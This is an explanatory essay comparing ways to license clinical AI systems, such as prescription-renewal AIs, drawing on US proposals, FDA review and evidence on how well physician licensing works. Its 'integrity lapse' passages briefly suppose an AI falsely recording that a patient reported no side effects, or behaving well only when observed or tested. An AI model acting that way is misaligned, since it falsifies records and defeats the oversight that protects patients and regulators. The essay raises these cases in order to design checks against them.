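# Licensing AI systems: the failures it is meant to prevent and the tools matched to each

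## What is a licence for an AI system, and which failures is it meant to prevent?

A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority requires proof that the applicant meets its standards, limits what the licence covers and can revoke it. Governments license physicians, pilots and drivers, and some already require permits for self-driving cars. Physicians, health-policy scholars and legislators in the United States now propose licensing AI systems that diagnose illness or prescribe drugs. Other proposals would license the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable available.

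Most of the vocabulary comes from the human professions. Before granting a licence, the authority asks for a qualification, such as an examination or a period of supervised practice. Supervised practice is real work done under human review, before the candidate gets wider autonomy or as a condition of it. The licence's scope of practice is the tasks, populations, places and degree of autonomy it covers. The licence holder is the person or company that has the permission and answers to the authority. For AI this is usually the developer or the operator, since software cannot pay a fine or attend a hearing. An audit is a review of records, systems or conduct by someone not responsible for them. If an audit or a complaint reveals a problem, the authority can restrict the licence (narrow it), suspend it (stop it until the holder meets conditions) or revoke it (end it).

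An AI system might renew prescriptions without a doctor looking at each case. When a patient with stable high blood pressure asks for another three months of tablets, the system checks the medical record and, if it finds no reason to refuse, sends the renewal to the pharmacy. Utah has let companies try versions of this by agreeing not to enforce certain rules against them (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). The state's medical board wants one such pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026).

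A government has several other instruments for such a system. Under registration, the company files its name and a description of the service and then starts work. The state knows whom to contact, but nobody has checked whether the renewals are sound. Under voluntary certification, an organisation tests the system and awards a mark, but untested competitors may still sell without one. Product approval is compulsory, like a licence, but it applies to a product, which the manufacturer may sell for a stated use after submitting evidence about it. Liability comes after harm, when a court orders whoever caused it to pay. With a licence, the authority demands proof beforehand and can also withdraw permission later, for conduct that no examination at the start would have shown.

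### Who or what holds the licence

An authority can license an AI system, its developer, its operator or the human who supervises it. US proposals and laws of the past two years include examples of all four.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of US physicians, would license one function of an AI system. Its October 2026 governance framework uses "licensure" to mean "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and distinguishes this from a licence to practise medicine, according to a physician's commentary, Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). In the headline of a later article, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA answers that AI cannot.

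Developers would hold the licence under the plan of Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a paper they wrote with Ateev Mehrotra. The developer would apply for a licence for its base model, the general model underneath a medical product, and the authority would specify that model's scope of practice, as Trang (2025) describes in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*

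*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures, licenses the operator. It creates a new type of health care provider, a company that a state licenses to deliver clinical services through AI. The company must designate a natural person who can bind it and receive legal papers, and a physician who oversees its clinical scope and safety protocols. Each licence carries an autonomy level. For chronic conditions, a system needs level L2 if a supervising clinician can step in, and L3 if no human supervises individual cases. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one.

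California still requires a human to hold the licence. From January 2027, Assembly Bill 1979 bars clinics, health facilities and physicians' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). An AI that renews prescriptions could therefore gather the facts in a clinic, but a licensed prescriber would have to make the decision. Existing licensing law may already cover some AI systems. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint in May 2026 that *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes as among the first tests of medical licensing rules against AI chatbots.

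The choice matters because it determines whom the authority can hold to account. Revoking a system's licence stops the software but compensates nobody. Nonalgorithmic points out that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. The Cicero licence binds a company, while software makes the decision and the physician involved carries no "per-se professional liability" for it. This seems a fair criticism of that clause but a weaker one of licensing companies in general. Aviation authorities license airlines and pilots separately, and a state could likewise license the operator and still keep a physician answerable.

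### Four classes of failure

A system fails through incompetence when it cannot do the licensed task to the required standard. For example, the renewal AI sends out three more months of a blood-pressure drug that can harm a fetus, although the record shows that the patient is now pregnant. The system was never reliable at connecting a patient's pregnancy with a drug's risk. Nobody has lied, and nothing has changed since approval.

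An integrity lapse is a failure that occurs because the licence holder or the system misleads the authority or users, or knowingly breaks rules that it is able to follow. For example, the company might leave the pregnancy cases out of the test results it submits. Or the system, instructed to ask every patient about side effects, might skip the question and record that the patient reported none. "Knowingly" is hard to apply to software, but a workable substitute is whether the system follows the rule when it is being observed and breaks it when it is not.

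An action is unaccountable when the patient and the authority can find no person or company to question, sanction or make pay for it. The harmed patient complains to the clinic. The clinic blames the vendor, the vendor blames the company whose model it rents, and that company cites terms of use that forbid medical decisions.

Drift after approval is a mismatch between what the authority approved and what now operates, caused by a change in the system, its setting, its users or its use. For example, the model's owner may update it overnight, the pharmacy may change how it codes allergies, or the clinic may open the service to patients over eighty when the trial had none.

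The classes describe causes, so one bad renewal can belong to several of them. If an update makes the system worse at reading pregnancy codes, drift has produced incompetence. If the company sees the error rate climb and keeps quiet, there is also an integrity lapse, and if the contracts leave nobody in charge of watching the error rate, the harm may end as unaccountable action. Unaccountable action differs from the other classes because it need not cause any wrong renewals, but it removes the incentive to prevent them and leaves the patient without compensation. The classes are still worth separating because they need different remedies. For example, a harder examination does not stop a company from hiding results, and naming a responsible official does not improve the software's knowledge of pharmacology.

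### The economic case for checking beforehand

Checks before deployment cost money and delay services that some patients need now, so they need a justification. The standard economic justifications are that some buyers cannot judge quality and some wrongdoers cannot pay for the harm they cause.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a market in which sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. In his example, the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At a price p of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer who sees only the price therefore values a car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So nobody buys at any price,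 even though every trade would have left both sides better off. Akerlof listed licensing, along with guarantees and brand names, among the institutions that counteract the problem.

A clinic choosing an AI system to renew prescriptions is in roughly this position if every vendor quotes a similar test score and only the vendor knows how its system handles rare cases. Voluntary certification would solve much of this problem if buyers checked for it and bore the consequences of ignoring it. But the patient who takes the tablets usually did not choose the vendor, which is a better argument for making licences compulsory than the clinic's lack of information.

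Hayne Leland found in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that a minimum standard is more likely to improve such a market when buyers are sensitive to quality, demand falls little as prices rise, extra quality is cheap to provide, and buyers place little value on low-quality service. Medicine fits the first two conditions well. The last is more doubtful, since a patient with no doctor within two hours' drive may reasonably prefer a mediocre renewal service to none. The Cicero Institute bases its case on this point, arguing that shortages and waiting times already harm patients and that delay prolongs the harm.

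Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard is more likely to set it too high than too low, because scarcity raises its members' incomes. The Cicero bill guards against this by requiring a two-thirds vote of an advisory board for any rule that restricts what licensed AI may do. Nonalgorithmic replies that the two-thirds rule, a cap on damages and the bill's insurance mandates plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies. Suspicion of both physicians and vendors is reasonable, and it suggests that neither should control the standard.

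Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough. Suppose a start-up with $10 million in assets runs a prescription-renewal system that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, but the start-up can lose only its $10 million, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. It will therefore turn down a $500,000 safeguard that would remove the danger. Shavell added that wrongdoers often escape suit because victims cannot trace the harm. For example, a missed drug interaction in an elderly patient can look much like the patient's illness.

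Shavell also gives two reasons to favour liability. Companies generally know more than regulators about the risks they run, and courts spend money only when harm has occurred. The knowledge gap is large for AI, because the developer has test logs that no authority has seen. Shavell therefore treated regulation and liability as complements. Insurance also affects how well liability works. The Cicero bill requires cover equivalent to a physician's malpractice insurance, which narrows the gap between the harm a company causes and what it pays. But the bill also limits non-economic damages for companies on a two-year provisional licence, so the gap widens again for the systems with the shortest record.

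### Two proposals for clinical AI

In their plan, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Bressman and colleagues compare current worries about generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images, with late-nineteenth-century worries about quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors, which led to licensing. They base their plan on how nurse practitioners and physician assistants practise under supervision. Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the plan's components.

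A renewal AI would first take "AI national board examinations", technical tests of each competence the developer claims. It would then serve an AI "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health system. The licence would name the functions, the patients and the degree of autonomy. Each hospital's AI committee would decide which licensed functions to allow there, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a threshold. Every year the developer would rerun updated benchmarks and report clinical results. Digital boards would hear complaints and could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence. They would also keep a public database of disciplined models. In the preferred version of the proposal, a new federal board would oversee all this. In another version, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would assess systems before use and state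 medical boards would handle discipline.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel followed in *JAMA* in April 2026. The opening of their paper in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) explains that they are concerned with agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman argued for the plan on the grounds that AI that makes existing clinicians faster can only stretch a workforce that is tens of thousands of physicians short, whereas systems that handle a defined part of care on their own would add to it.

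Bergman illustrated the licensing steps with a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which human candidates only have to pass. It would also have to pass any relevant specialty examination. It would then work under supervision in the clinic for a set volume of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases. Only after that would it get a licence, which would last one or two years and cover a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services, fund it with developers' fees and make its decisions binding on the states. States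 would still set the rules on scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

| Component | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Technical tests for each predefined competence | Human median or better on all three USMLE steps, plus specialty examinations | Incompetence |
| Supervised practice | Pilot in an accredited centre | Set volume of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Incompetence, and some integrity lapses |
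| Scope of practice | Functions, populations and autonomy | Defined tasks in one setting | Incompetence, and drift in use |
| Local control | Hospital committees grant and withdraw privileges | Institution tests on its own patients, monitors and retires tools | Drift after approval |
| Retesting and renewal | Annual rerun of updated benchmarks, with clinical reports | Licence expires after one or two years | Drift after approval |
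| Discipline | Digital boards and a public database | Federal monitoring, state enforcement | Integrity lapses and unaccountable action |
| Responsibility for harm | Clinician and institution for restricted or high-risk uses; developer as autonomy rises | Deploying institution carries a real share | Unaccountable action |

The plans differ most over what the licence covers. Bressman and colleagues would license the base model and let hospitals adapt the permission locally. Bergman and colleagues would license a particular model in a particular setting, because, Bergman writes, "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Bergman's argument is stronger, since the same prescription-renewal AI may be safe in a clinic with complete records and dangerous in one where half the patients get other drugs elsewhere. The hospital committees in Bressman's plan would catch some of this, provided that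 every hospital has a competent one.

Both offer the least protection against integrity lapses. The annual benchmarks and clinical reports are reliable only if the people who produce them are honest, and a complaints board depends on someone noticing the harm. Bergman's insistence on local testing helps, because a local test would expose an exaggerated claim whether or not the vendor believed it. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, as proof that good performance reports from a vendor do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. However, local testing would not expose a system that behaves well only during tests.

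### The editorial's objections

The journal printed the first of these plans with an editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the plan a "clever thought experiment" and are broadly sympathetic. They write that generative models are probabilistic and so make errors that resemble human ones, such as mistakes from missing knowledge or lapses of judgment. Licensing already provides for closer supervision of some tasks than others. They think existing regulation is adequate for many single-purpose tools.

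Their main reservation is that someone must still evaluate a model's specific potential for harm before deployment, so some central regulation will probably have to stay. Bressman and colleagues partly concede this by keeping a role for the FDA, which would spare developers fifty separate state reviews. Bergman's federal office would address the objection directly, but it would require an act of Congress.

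The editorial also calls responsibility for AI-generated decisions, and liability for errors, a "thorny question". Bressman and colleagues propose that liability move from the clinician and the hospital to the developer as the AI's autonomy grows. According to Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, they expect clear liability to let insurance markets form. The rule is sensible for a renewal AI that acts alone on low-risk cases, but it is harder to apply where a clinician nominally supervises thousands of renewals and reads almost none of them.

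Finally, Rittenberg and colleagues doubt whether anyone can build a body for AI with the expertise that medical boards have for physicians. This looks like their most serious objection, because every component in the table depends on such a body. Bergman would fund it with fees and take its benchmarks from the organisations that accredit hospitals and residency programmes. That would provide money and clinical knowledge, but not necessarily people who can inspect a model.

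### How a licence would differ from device clearance

The FDA regulates much medical software as a device. Manufacturers often use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. General-purpose chatbots are nonetheless in clinical use, largely without regulation.

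Bressman and colleagues, as summarised by Dattani, see three mismatches between medical device review and generative AI. Device review assumes a fixed algorithm that a regulator can examine once, but developers update generative models constantly. It assumes a narrow use, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions, but one general model might read scans, dose drugs and counsel patients. It also assumes that one manufacturer is in control, but a medical product may combine one company's model with another's adjustments and a third's plug-ins.

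The FDA would clear the renewal AI for a stated use based on evidence about the product, and any clinic could then buy it. The FDA can force a recall, but a clearance does not expire. Under Bergman's model, a licence would cover one setting and lapse unless the holder renewed it. Under Bressman's model, a board would also hear complaints about how the system behaves in use.

The FDA may be moving closer to assessing AI devices as clinicians are assessed. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that outlines a "competency-based" assessment inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. Benchmarks would cover clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviours, communication and generalisability across different populations (DHInsights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). Devices might be measured against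 a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Confirmation in clinical settings could include "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a live workflow without affecting care (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency leans towards Bergman's side on the question that divides the two licensing plans, because it would evaluate the finished device and "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

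The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at the start in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which is close to the logic of a provisional licence. Lenz is sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). She writes that the FDA has offered this trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* takes no position on legal authority and does not commit the agency to any action. Covington estimates in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

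Even if the FDA adopted all of it, the agency would still be judging products, while the states decide who may practise medicine. A federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would link the two decisions. An AI system would count as a practitioner able to prescribe a drug if a state statute authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it, even under an emergency authorisation. The bill was introduced in January 2025 and was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. Its single operative paragraph does not require supervised practice, set a renewal date or provide for a licence holder. The FDA's review would address incompetence and part of drift, and the rest would depend on what each state put in its statute.

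## Which failures do licensing tools catch in human professions?

Physicians are the best-studied licensed profession. Researchers have compared their examination scores, student files and years in practice with later complaints, disciplinary action and patient deaths. Nearly all of these studies compare licensed doctors with one another, so they can show whether a tool identifies doctors who will later do badly, but not whether patients would fare worse if anyone could practise. A few economists have studied that second question by comparing places and periods with different licensing rules.

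### Examinations and incompetence

The most informative study of a licensing examination comes from Canada. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed all 3,424 physicians who took the national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then held licences in Ontario or Quebec. In that examination, physicians mark each candidate on 20 cases with people trained to play patients. The candidates had also taken a written examination, usually at the end of medical school. The researchers counted the complaints against each physician, over the first 2 to 12 years of practice, that provincial regulators upheld after investigation.

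Physicians who scored in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. Other parts of the examinations predicted complaints better or worse. The table lists each score's reliability, which measures from 0 to 1 how consistently it ranks candidates, and the relative rate of upheld complaints when the score is two standard deviations lower. A relative rate of 1 means no difference, and the rates are adjusted for sex, specialty, country of training and province.

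| Score | Reliability | Relative rate of complaints (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills: communication | 0.41 | 1.38 (1.18–1.62) |
| Clinical skills: gathering data | 0.66 | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Clinical skills: problem solving | 0.54 | 1.02 (0.88–1.19) |
| Written: clinical decisions | 0.64 | 1.51 (1.25–1.84) |
| Written: multiple choice | 0.91 | 1.25 (1.03–1.50) |

Scores for gathering data and solving problems did not predict complaints, even those about quality of care. The written questions on clinical decisions were the strongest predictor, and their designers had built them around the points in a case where physicians tend to make errors that affect the patient. So the choice of questions seems to matter a great deal, and a realistic format does not guarantee a useful score.

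The study also gives little help in setting a pass mark, because complaints rose steadily as communication scores fell, with no score below which they suddenly jumped. The examination would miss most of the problems that lead to complaints. The researchers estimated that communication scores in the bottom quarter explained about 10 per cent of upheld complaints. Complaints are themselves an imperfect measure, since patients do not notice every error.

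Later American studies count deaths instead. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, physicians based in hospitals, and 455,120 admissions of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Patients whose hospitalist scored in the top quarter of the certification examination were 8 per cent less likely to die within seven days of admission than those whose hospitalist scored in the bottom quarter, according to *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors Are Associated with Fewer Deaths*, from the American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the examination. Patients rarely choose their hospitalist, so it is less likely that the better scorers simply had healthier patients.

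The same study found no association between the ratings that supervisors had given these doctors during training and deaths or readmissions, which suggests that supervised practice is not always more informative than an examination. But *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 9,340 physicians, those whom supervisors had rated below target for professionalism and communication were more likely to draw patient complaints in their first year of independent practice. Supervisors apparently notice how a trainee treats people more reliably than they notice gaps in knowledge.

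This research also has a conflict of interest, because organisations that run the exams helped to fund or conduct it. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2024) covers 196,881 hospital admissions in Pennsylvania for five diagnoses. It links higher scores on the USMLE, the exam that Bergman and colleagues would set for clinical AI, with fewer deaths in hospital and shorter stays. Researchers from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the USMLE, wrote the paper. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) is a medical education blogger's critique of its faults, nearly 45 minutes long. The Canadian examination body part-funded Tamblyn's study, and ABIM's own researchers worked on Gray's. The results are consistent across countries and outcomes, so they probably don't depend on who paid for the research. Independent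 replication would still be worth having before anyone copies the model for software.

### Student records and integrity lapses

Examinations are much worse at predicting misconduct. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 graduates of three US medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 graduates who had no disciplinary record, matched by school and graduation year. Researchers who did not know which doctors had been disciplined searched their student files for criticism of their behaviour.

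Thirty-nine per cent of the disciplined doctors had a record of unprofessional behaviour as students, compared with 19 per cent of the others. The odds ratio after adjustment was 3.0 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). It was 8.5 for students whose files repeatedly described them as irresponsible, for example because they missed clinics or did not follow up on patients, but that estimate is based on only 20 disciplined doctors and 4 others (interval 1.8 to 40). Scores on the early licensing examination did not help predict discipline (odds ratio 0.9), although they were missing for many of the doctors.

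At least 74 per cent of the 740 violations counted as "unprofessional", a category that covers drug and alcohol use, negligence and missed training requirements as well as lapses of integrity. Fraud and improper billing made up 3 per cent of violations, and criminal convictions 6 per cent. Boards attributed only 6 per cent to incompetence or ill health, so discipline is largely a tool against bad conduct.

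LeBlanc (2007), in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records*, warned against reading the result backwards, from bad behaviour in school to discipline later. The relative risk roughly holds in that direction because discipline is rare, but the absolute risk can still be small. Suppose that boards eventually discipline 3 per cent of 10,000 graduates, and that the proportions in the study hold. About 117 of the 300 disciplined doctors would have a bad student record, and so would about 1,860 of the 9,700 others. If boards refused a licence to everyone with such a record, they would turn away both groups, and the doctors who would never have been disciplined would outnumber the rest by about 16 to 1.

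A record like this is therefore a good reason to watch someone more closely but a poor reason to exclude them. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends roughly this approach. Boards would require applicants to disclose discipline during medical school, much as US lawyers must show good character before admission to the bar, and would consider that discipline if someone later reports the doctor for misconduct.

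### Recertification and drift after approval

A doctor who passed an examination in 1985 may not have kept up with medicine since. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations, from 59 articles, of how knowledge or quality of care varied with a physician's age or years in practice. In 32 of them (52 per cent), performance fell with experience on every outcome measured. In another 13, it fell on some outcomes and showed no association on the rest. Thirteen found no association, two found that performance rose and then fell, and only two found any improvement without a later decline.

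The clearest results concern knowledge, where all 12 studies found a decline. In a survey of 1,211 physicians about heart attack treatments, those under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. The evidence on patient outcomes is thinner. The strongest study, of 39,007 heart attack patients, found that mortality rose 0.5 per cent for each year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27, so the result just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

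Choudhry and colleagues counted how many studies pointed in each direction but did not pool their effects, so their review does not give the size of the typical decline. Most of the studies also compared older and younger doctors at a single point in time, so the differences may reflect older doctors' earlier education rather than any decline. This distinction matters less to a licensing authority than to a psychologist, because either way the knowledge the doctor was licensed on no longer matches the work.

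Retesting doctors, the obvious remedy, has had disappointing results. In the United States, specialty boards such as the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) do most of the retesting. Their certificates are separate from a state licence, but many hospitals require them. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked recertification with better outcomes, 14 found no association and 3 found worse outcomes. Preventable hospital admissions did not fall. A study of Veterans Affairs medical centres found no difference in care between doctors whose certificates had to be renewed and doctors who held permanent certificates under older rules.

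A newer ABIM study covers more than 4,000 hospitalists who took the board's quarterly knowledge test in 2022 and 2023. Seven-day patient mortality was 8 per cent lower for doctors in the top quarter of scores than for those in the bottom quarter. Because the patients' hospital stays came before the doctors took the test, the study is good evidence that the test can find doctors who have fallen behind, but no evidence that taking it improves them. To use the result, a board would have to act on low scores, for example by retraining those doctors or limiting what they may do. The testing is also expensive. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* cites an estimate of $23,607 per general internist over ten years, with a very wide margin of error.

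### Discipline

Medical boards seldom act, and their actions are usually mild. Papadakis and colleagues put the national rate of disciplinary action in 2003 at 0.3 per cent of about 725,000 practising physicians. *Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations* reports 7,942 board actions in the United States in 2015, of which more than 1,200 restricted a licence. In Tamblyn's cohort, regulators upheld 696 complaints. None led to immediate loss of a licence, 71 led to recommendations for counselling, training or discipline, and the rest ended in warnings.

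In the same cohort, 584 physicians had at least one upheld complaint, and 118 of them had two or more. If complaints had fallen at random, in proportion to time in practice, about 70 would have had two or more. Some of the excess reflects specialty, since surgeons attract more complaints than other doctors. Grant and Alfred (2007), in *Sanctions and Recidivism*, studied US board records from 1994 to 2002 and found that doctors sanctioned in the earlier years were much more likely than their colleagues to be sanctioned in the later years. These results suggest that a warning often leaves the problem in place, but they don't show that discipline fails, because nobody knows how these doctors would have behaved without it.

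*Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* reports that a small proportion of practitioners can account for up to half of all claims. In *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019) built an algorithm from the records of 715,415 Australian practitioners in 14 professions to flag those at high risk of future complaints for the regulator. They describe early identification as "notoriously difficult".

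Discipline addresses unaccountable action almost by design. A complaint names a licensed person, and the Canadian regulators investigated every written complaint and obtained the physician's response. Patients therefore rarely lack someone to question about a doctor's actions, though compensation is left to courts and insurers.

### Does licensing as a whole improve outcomes?

The best evidence that licensing can prevent harm comes from childbirth. Midwives attended a large share of American births in the early twentieth century, and states and cities began to require licences for them at different times. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used those differences in timing between 1900 and 1940 to estimate that licensing reduced maternal mortality by around 7 per cent. The laws set a minimum standard where there had been none, in work where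 mistakes killed people and mothers had little means of judging a midwife's skill beforehand.

Raising an existing licensing standard may not improve quality. Most US states raised the education required of certified public accountants from 120 to 150 semester hours, in effect adding a fifth year of university. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) compared accountants who qualified before and after their states adopted the rule. Fewer people entered the profession, and the rule kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who did the extra year were no better, by measures such as career progress, than those who had not.

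*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimated the net effect of licensing in occupations that some states license and others do not. Its model assumes that licensing raises prices and the cost of training, but may also raise quality and so increase what customers are willing to pay. Licensing reduced the surplus, the value that workers and customers together gain from the occupation, by about 12 per cent. Workers bore about 70 per cent of that loss, chiefly because higher wages did not fully repay their training. Customers' greater willingness to pay offset about 80 per cent of the rise in prices, so they did seem to get some added value for the higher prices. The estimate provides little evidence about physicians, because every state licenses them.

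These results are compatible because a first basic standard in dangerous work is worth far more than an extra year of study for accountants or a licence for a trade that many states leave unregulated. For AI, then, a few requirements tied closely to known ways of causing harm would be easier to defend than a long list copied from medical training.

### Capture by incumbents

North Carolina's dental board provides an example of the self-interest that Leland's model predicts. Most of its members were practising dentists, and it sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

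Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that AI makes competent-looking judgment very cheap while the number of licensed people still sets its price. The difference goes to licence holders as economic rent, meaning income above what would be needed to keep them in the work. If an AI could renew a prescription for a few cents, prescribers would have more to lose from competition than they do today. Once large AI companies hold licences, they have a similar interest in limiting competition, since an expensive examination is a smaller burden for them than for a start-up.

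Defenders of licensing can reply that rules about entry and rules about conduct can be separated. A ban for fraud burdens only people who commit it, unlike an extra year of university, which burdens every newcomer. Since 2008, New South Wales has applied conduct rules alone to health workers who don't need to register, such as massage therapists. Anyone may start work, but all must follow a code of conduct, and a public commission can ban those who break it and endanger the public.

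This is a good reply to much of the economic criticism, since Barrios studied a pure entry rule, but it does not remove the danger of capture. The North Carolina dentists used enforcement letters, which look like conduct regulation, to protect a barrier to entry. Conduct rules alone also suit a massage therapist better than a prescription-renewal AI, which could reach thousands of patients before anyone filed a complaint. The more promising compromise for AI is to keep performance tests at entry and drop requirements with no shown link to performance.

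### What carries over to software

Software is much easier to examine than a person. The communication score in Tamblyn's study was based on only three or four cases, and the researchers estimated that a fair pass mark would need 10 to 14. Under a standard formula, making a test k times as long, with similar cases, raises its reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from 0.41, a test three and a half times as long reaches about 0.71, and one a hundred times as long reaches 0.99. A board could run an AI through 350 simulated patients at little cost, which it could not do with a doctor.

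Testing a system on many cases can also detect rare errors. If it handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate on such cases is below about 1 in 1,000. But adding cases does not fix a badly chosen test. In the Canadian data, the score for gathering data was more reliable than the score for communication, yet it did not predict complaints. Examinations also predict results in humans partly because people who answer decision questions well tend to manage patients well. Lovén argues that AI has broken the link between competent-looking output and underlying competence. The correlation between examination scores and patient deaths was found in doctors, and researchers would have to establish it separately for software.

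One examination can cover every identical copy of an AI system, and one repair can reach them all, but the copies also share every fault. A human doctor who keeps up with trials may correct a colleague who still believes in lidocaine, whereas a second opinion from the same model will tend to repeat the first. Suspending a doctor removes only that doctor's appointments, but suspending a widely used AI may close a service in hundreds of clinics on the same day, which will make a board reluctant to act.

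Discipline is the licensing tool that transfers least well to AI. A doctor who loses a licence loses an income, a reputation and the benefit of years of training, and that prospect deters other doctors from misconduct. An AI has no career to lose, so a sanction can only deter the company behind it. A system's past conduct also doesn't predict its future conduct the way a student's does. Papadakis and colleagues found traits that persisted for decades, but an update can change a model's behaviour overnight, and a company can retire a model with a bad record and sell its successor under a new name. The conduct records worth keeping are therefore mostly those of developers or operators.

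Companies are harder to hold to a professional standard than doctors are. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that doctors owe a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, while private developers owe their main duty to shareholders. Software engineers generally have no licence and no settled standard of care, and a fault in an AI system can rarely be traced to one member of a team. A licence for an AI operator could create some of these duties by law, but it would start without the professional habits that medical boards have long relied on.

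## Can an examination show that an AI system is competent?

An examiner could give the prescription-renewal AI 300 written cases, each with a patient's record and a request, and mark whether it was right to renew. The licensing authority mainly wants to know how the system will handle the requests that patients send next year, and it can only infer that from the results in several steps.

The authority first treats the examination cases as a sample. If a system gets 285 of 300 randomly sampled cases right, it scores 95 per cent, and its score on all cases of that kind is probably within about 2.5 points of that. The authority then takes the score as a sign of an ability, such as recognising when a drug has become dangerous for a particular patient. That inference holds only if the system used the ability to reach its answers and did not, for example, remember them. Finally, the authority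 assumes that the ability will carry over to a clinic where records have gaps, patients describe side effects badly and somebody has to act on the system's output.

Psychologists call the strength of this chain construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score language models. A benchmark has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) points out that validity concerns how people interpret and use a score. The same test can therefore be valid for one claim and invalid for another. The 300 cases might be good evidence that the system knows which drugs harm a fetus but poor evidence that it can run a renewal service.

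### Where the chain breaks for AI

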